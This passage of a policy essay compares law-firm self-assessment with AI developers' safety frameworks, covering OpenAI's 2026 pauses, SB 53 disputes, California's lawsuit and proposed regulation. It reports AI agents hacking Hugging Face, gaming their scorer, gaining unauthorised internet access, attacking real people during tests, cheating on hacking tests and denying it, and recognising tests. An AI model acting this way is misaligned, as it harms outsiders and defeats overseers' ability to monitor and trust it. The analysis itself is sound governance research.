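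The second reason is the best evidence that a framework affected OpenAI's conduct. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might be Critical, then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not just in training and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and a significant number of jobs had to stop until they complied. The Critical threshold gave staff a reason to treat Astra differently from other models before it had harmed anyone.

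Still, the attack was probably the larger cause. OpenAI halted some research immediately after it, before the decision on Astra, and many of the later rules dealt with what had gone wrong. Before the attack, the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its biggest training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The company had analysed its own risks, as management-based regulation expects firms to do, but had missed an important one. The attack began in a test of hacking ability, the kind of test that a framework calls for.

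The new rules take too many resources to be mere paperwork. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call had received an alarm and let the test continue.

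Part of this monitoring is reading the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI replied that it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

### September's pause and the new safety cases

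The August measures were not enough, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents' activity on government websites.

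By then the company was also under much more outside pressure. On 9 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned over the risk of human extinction, in a post that spread widely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown.

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would act without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Internal review seems to have worked in this case. But the announcement came a day before AI executives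 were due to meet President Trump, and an outsider can't know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without that meeting approaching.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, each run would have a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers already write these. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

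By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases in some form, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real changes, and the ban on internet access is especially easy to check from inside the company. But OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are convincing.

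Anthropic similarly suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

| Change | Part played by the framework | Incident | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some: Astra might be "Critical" | Hugging Face attack | Some |
| Extra monitoring of Astra | Probably the main reason | In the background | Little visible |
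| OpenAI's September pause | None visible | Unauthorised internet access | Strong |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | In the background | Strong |
| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | Goes beyond the old framework | Several | Strong |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | None visible | Actions on real websites | Some |

These judgements are rough, and the public record is biased against frameworks. A framework's failure may make the news, but outsiders may never hear that one led a company to add a safeguard or delay a model by a month. Even so, most of the big changes of 2026 followed an incident that the company's planning had not prevented. OpenAI itself said that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Axios reports that most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

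### The first dispute under SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that this rating required extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks.

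OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work by itself for extended periods, and that this model didn't. It told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that it was confident it had complied with the law. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

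Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous at all. Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI has no definitive test for it. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks.

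The framework had some effect here, since OpenAI gave the model an unwelcome rating and formally reviewed it. But when that rating could have triggered further duties, OpenAI decided what its own rule meant in the same week it released the model. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI misread the rule, which is difficult because OpenAI wrote it and can say what it meant.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

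### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important case so far began on 16 November 2026, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice.

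The older laws have some advantages for Bonta. A case under SB 53 would depend largely on OpenAI's published framework, which may barely cover research models under test. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can rely on anything OpenAI told the public about its safety. That law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, though a court may count a great many violations. More importantly, a judge can order the company to change how it works. Bonta is also asking for OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

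One allegation is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If Bonta can prove this, promises that a company leaves out of its compliance framework may still have legal consequences. The two-document arrangement would then give companies less legal protection, though this might also lead them to promise less everywhere.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its public list had 19 cases in mid-October. The two numbers may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, the public had heard about less than a quarter of the incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

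OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The company cites the technical report it published and the outside investigation it allowed as evidence of openness.

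Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits filed a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm from their models. This amounts to saying that the frameworks are inadequate even if the companies follow them, which goes further than accusing a developer of breaking its framework. Private groups can't bring such a claim under SB 53, and a court may decide that they can't bring it under the Unfair Competition Law either.

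Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations remain untested. Bonta defended the state's suit in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

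## Where the comparison between law firms and AI developers holds and fails

Self-assessment in New South Wales probably worked because directors learned from it, with a regulator overseeing them to keep them honest. Several features of law firms made this easier, and AI developers don't share all of them.

| Condition | New South Wales law firms | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Years of complaints | A short record for some hazards, none for others |
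| Commercial motive | Better service usually pays | Some safety work pays, but delay is expensive |
| Sanctions | A director could lose the right to practise | Mostly fines on the company |
| The regulator | Few staff, but they knew the work | Legal powers and technical knowledge in different offices |
| Number of firms | Hundreds | Roughly five to eight |
| Harm | Usually limited, and clients could complain | Possibly catastrophic, often to outsiders |
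| What the firm assesses | Its own files and procedures | Models that may notice a test |

### Hazards with and without a history

A law firm director in Sydney who reached the objective on delay already knew what a failure would look like. The regulator had built its list from common complaints, and the next year's complaints were likely to be about the same things. A developer assessing whether it could lose control of a model has much less to guide it. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. Two companies could both conclude that they had these risks under control and mean quite different things.

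For other hazards, the incidents of 2026 provide enough of a record that a regulator could quickly write a decent list of precautions: seal off test environments, monitor every run in which a model can use tools, stop a test when an alarm goes off, and promptly tell outsiders when an agent has entered their systems. Any competent developer would recognise these items, just as any competent solicitor recognised the ten objectives. The list would still have required OpenAI to change its practices, because it fell short on at least two of the items before the Hugging Face attack.

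The condition therefore holds fairly well for AI agents that exceed their instructions. It fails for engineered pandemics and for a permanent loss of control, because a record would exist only after the harm that self-assessment is meant to prevent. Food processors also plan for hazards that have never occurred in their own plants, but they know what temperature kills the bacteria, and nobody yet understands the inside of a large AI model that well.

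### What caution costs

Law firms make money by serving clients well, but an AI developer that delays may lose its lead. In its blueprint for federal law, which Khan examines clause by clause, OpenAI expects AI that improves itself to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations", so this problem may get worse.

Still, plenty of safety work pays for itself. Business customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or breaks into a supplier's network, so a developer has selfish reasons to prevent both. But the company gains only from the part of the benefit that reaches it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent an expected $400 million of harm, of which $30 million would fall on the company in lost customers and legal bills. The company would expect to lose $20 million by adopting the safeguard, even though the total benefit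 far exceeds the cost. If the company's share of the harm were $60 million, it would adopt the safeguard without any law, once it had noticed the problem. Self-assessment can help a company notice a problem, but it doesn't change how much of the harm falls on the company.

### The bonus scheme in In re Phillips

Law firms also face conflicts between profit and duty, and an Arizona case shows what can happen to a written policy when staff are paid in ways that conflict with it. Jeffrey Phillips founded and ran a Phoenix firm that represented about 33,000 clients between 2004 and 2006 and had 250 employees, 38 of them lawyers. In 2002, Phillips had accepted a public censure and two years' probation for poor supervision. The order required the firm to stop basing bonuses for staff who signed up clients only on the number of clients or the fees they brought in.

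Schneyer recounts that the firm complied by adopting a written ban on high-pressure tactics, which the state bar approved, and by adding other factors, such as attitude and appearance, to the bonus formula. But the non-lawyers who dealt with clients still earned more when clients stayed. When a client who was applying for American citizenship tried to leave, an employee warned that he was "looking to lose his citizenship". The employee also hinted that the firm could have the police look into his immigration status if he stopped a payment.

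The official who heard the case found that the new factors hardly mattered, because most of them, unlike client numbers, were impossible to measure. The bonuses had motivated the misconduct, and the written ban was no defence. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld these findings in *In the Matter of Jeffrey Phillips* in 2010. It suspended Phillips for six months and banned bonuses that depended even partly on clients retained, cancellations, fees or refunds. The court explained that supervisors don't have to guarantee their employees' conduct, but must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm's practices, not just its policies, comply.

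Two members of the disciplinary commission thought the recommended sanctions were too harsh. They noted that fewer than 1% of the firm's 33,000 cases had shown problems and that most law firms reward productivity. Schneyer applauds the attempt to enforce the duty but suspects that the authorities partly punished Phillips for what employees had done.

The obvious equivalent at an AI company would be a bonus that grows when a model ships on time. The framework might let a safety team delay a release, but it may have little effect if the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold would lose money by finding that it has. Little is public about how developers set bonuses, so outsiders can't tell how common such bonuses are. A regulator could ask developers, though neither the ten objectives in New South Wales nor the ten topics in the American AI laws include pay. It could also copy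 Arizona and ban release-linked bonuses for anyone who decides whether a model is safe enough. Such a ban would be inexpensive, but it would not help much if the same people owned a lot of the company's shares.

A less obvious parallel lies in how the models are trained. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, then instruct them to stay within limits, much as a firm might ban pressure in its manual but encourage it with a bonus. The agents' attempts to trick their scorer in the Hugging Face case fit this pattern. An inspector who read only the written rules, at the law firm or the AI company, would have missed the cause of the problem.

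### Sanctions and the people who apply them

Phillips also lost any right to the firm's income during the suspension. None of the AI framework laws includes a comparable penalty for chief executives. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, which is proportionally the same as fining a solicitor with a $150,000 salary $7.50.

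Developers face heavier threats than these fines. California is suing OpenAI under older laws, and the EU can order a recall. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adds that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". But a solicitor could protect a practising certificate by fixing the firm's systems, while a developer has no guarantee that a better framework would get its model past such a block.

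The regulators differ too. New South Wales had very few staff, but an experienced lawyer can usually tell whether a firm's method of checking for conflicts of interest would work. Judging an AI developer's safeguards takes much rarer skills, though some governments have them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method of getting round them rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, so it can also tell when safeguards improve. But UK AISI is a research organisation and can't fine anyone. The American states that can fine developers don't appear to have a comparable team of testers.

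### A handful of very large firms

The New South Wales regulator oversaw hundreds of incorporated practices, so it could see which weaknesses were common and pass on what worked. Researchers could look for a pattern across 620 firms. Nobody can do that with five AI developers, especially when they differ in almost every respect and serious incidents are rare.

Having only a few firms makes supervision easier, however. ARI proposes a standing team of examiners for frontier developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. No government could afford such a team for every solicitor in Sydney. But a court can close one law firm and its clients will find another. Officials would hesitate to stop one of five frontier developers, because doing so would affect millions of customers and perhaps national security.

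Firm size also matters. Most of the New South Wales practices were small, and small firms seem to have the most to gain from better management. Schneyer cites figures showing that in California in 2001, the 56% of lawyers who worked alone or in firms of fewer than ten accounted for 95% of disciplinary investigations. He accepts that almost all large American firms already had the controls he had found lacking twenty years earlier. Frontier developers, with their compliance departments and long policy documents, look more like those large firms. They may therefore learn less from completing a self-assessment form, though the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring suggest that a large, expert organisation can still miss something basic.

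### Harm to people who never hired the firm

Most failures at a law firm affect one client at a time. The client complains, the firm refunds the money or finds the lost file, and the next client may get better treatment. A scheme based on self-assessment can tolerate many mistakes because complaints will eventually expose a careless director.

A developer's worst mistakes might be impossible to fix. Nobody can take back a stolen model or an engineered virus once it has spread. A regulator also cannot count on the victims to complain, since many of them would not be customers.

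Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, because the company itself noticed and reported the attack, and OpenAI then changed a great deal. A near miss can therefore partly substitute for a complaint, if the victim can detect it and it comes before something worse. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could investigate a break-in, and a school or small clinic might never have noticed one.

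### When a model suspects a test

Lawyers may behave better while an inspector is in the building, but the inspector can still read files from last year. Much of a developer's self-assessment consists of testing models, and recent models often consider that they might be in a test. In the Phillips case, the disciplinary commission wanted to let the state bar send unidentified testers to the firm at random times. The bar hadn't asked for this and the court dropped it, but it could have worked, because employees would have had trouble telling a tester from a real client.

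UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Asking the model does not reliably solve this. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute checked for cheating on hacking tests did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked.

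Developers are fairly open about the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blogger cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's documentation and complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the results.

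Tests can still be useful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, often reasoning on poor grounds that the people were simulated. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

A calculation with invented numbers supports this advice, but it also suggests that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Suppose 20% of new models are unsafe, and a safe model misbehaves in 5% of tests. If an unsafe model misbehaves in 80% of tests, one pass reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 5%. If unsafe models often detect signs of a test and so misbehave in only 30%, a pass reduces that chance only to about 16%. A failure still raises it to 60%, but a developer's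 self-assessment mostly lists passes.

### Where AI developers are better placed

An AI developer can check its past work on a scale that no solicitor could match. A small law firm has no record of most of its phone calls, while a developer can keep transcripts of nearly everything its agents do and has the staff and computing power to search them. After Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real systems during tests, it widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

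Outsiders helped here too. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's original search had missed, and the company found them only while gathering material for METR.

Government testers provide another check that law firms never had. The incident that Järviniemi and colleagues studied happened at UK AISI, which made it public on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the institute's own analysis were both published on 23 October. Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Readers can compare the developer's and the tester's analyses of the same behaviour.

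Outside testing carries its own risks, since in this case the tester had deliberately given the model internet access. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests afterwards. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests in real time.

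Developers also face much more public scrutiny. A New South Wales firm sent its form to the regulator, whereas anyone can read a developer's framework, and watchdogs, rivals and reporters do. Newspapers would not investigate whether a small law firm had kept a promise to clients, such as returning calls within a day.

In some respects, all of this makes problems easier to find at AI developers than at law firms, but it does less to make a company act on a problem when acting is expensive. Most proposals for stronger laws try to add pressure to act.

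### Minimum standards

Minimum standards set by an outside body would give developers something like the professional duties that lawyers already had. Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set standards for five kinds of risk, including weapons, hacking and loss of control, and update them regularly. A developer could no longer escape an inconvenient promise by rewriting its framework. Caution would also be less of a competitive disadvantage, since American rivals would have to meet the same standards.

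ARI would raise the minimum when a developer proves that a stronger measure is feasible. A careful developer might then publicise a good safeguard so that its rivals have to adopt it, or might keep quiet to avoid making the safeguard compulsory for itself. ARI would also let the regulator relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. That would be very hard to establish for a hazard that nobody can measure, so a useless rule might survive for years.

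A standard has to be precise to be easy to enforce, but precise standards go out of date. American law firm partners must make "reasonable efforts" to manage their firms well. Schneyer blames the vagueness of that phrase for much of the failure to enforce the duty, because lawyers facing discipline are entitled to fair notice of what counts as a breach. The Phillips case took more than three years from formal complaint to final decision, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete. For urgent dangers, ARI suggests emergency orders that take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

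Khan also warns that if Congress overrode state AI laws, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes, before the federal standards were ready, developers could end up with neither. This is a realistic worry, since a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. ARI's version would let states keep stricter laws, which avoids the gap but leaves companies with more than one set of rules.

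### Independent assurance

A standard achieves little unless someone outside the company can tell whether it is being met. Independent assurance would supply the expertise that state regulators lack. It would also partly replace client complaints as a way to learn about problems without relying on the company to report them.

ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. Private verifiers might later check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would decide whether the frameworks were good enough. To keep verifiers from being lenient with developers, fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Khan also leans towards government examiners. Building a private industry makes sense when there are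 too many firms for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier labs.

Staffing is the main cost. A draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Khan thinks the bigger obstacle for the government is competing with the AI labs' salaries. Many of the best candidates would come from those labs and might hope to return, so CAISI would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

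Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. If CAISI had too few staff for its workload, the testing requirement could therefore achieve little. Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That would be a real sanction, but it would rely heavily on tests that models may recognise. Government examiners would face the same difficulty as the developers, so they would also need to read logs and question staff.

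### Liability

Liability addresses the commercial motive most directly. If the company in the earlier example had to pay for all $400 million of the expected harm, the $50 million safeguard would be an easy decision, and no official would need to think of it first. Courts already make American law firms pay for their lawyers' negligence, which gives the firms a reason to control it, especially when the price of insurance depends on past claims. Schneyer mentions an insurer of large firms that requires each firm to appoint a partner responsible for preventing losses.

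Liability works less well when the harm is very small or very large. Schneyer cites a finding from the mid-1980s that over 70% of people entitled to damages for legal malpractice would have received less than $1,000, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. With AI, the damages might be more than anyone could pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would turn down a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk.

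Insurance would not solve this, because insurers set prices from past claims and the worst AI hazards have produced none. Khan also objects that paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it. Liability therefore best suits incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which are serious enough to sue over but small enough that the developer can pay the damages. Even then, a court needs to know what the developer should have done. OpenAI's blueprint would preserve liability for "severe harms" but doesn't specify what standard of care a developer must meet. Liability would work better alongside a minimum standard than as a substitute for one.

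### Safety cases that a regulator reviews

OpenAI now writes safety cases for its models but judges them itself. If a regulator judged them, the company would have to convince somebody who doesn't profit from the release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer should assume a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways already work this way, and approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

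This is the most promising fix for hazards with no history, because the company has to explain why a disaster is unlikely instead of just comparing itself with a list of past failures. It would also expose a weak framework, because a developer would have to argue that a model below the framework's danger threshold is safe enough, not just report that its model is below it.

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because good rules are hard to write and the few companies involved have the resources to do the work. But each review depends on expert judgement, so reviews may be inconsistent or show favouritism, and the public may be unable to check a long technical document that is partly secret. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics worry that a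 polished argument creates false confidence.

It would also be hard to prove that an AI model is safe enough. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A clean record could not show that a model meets this limit, because by a standard rule of thumb it would take about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. Nuclear engineers estimate such small risks by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts.

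The illustrative case is instead based on the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That may be convincing for a weak model, but it will fail for very capable models, which matter most. Their developers would have to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't try to do harm. Much of the evidence that a model won't try to do harm would come from tests that it may have recognized as tests.
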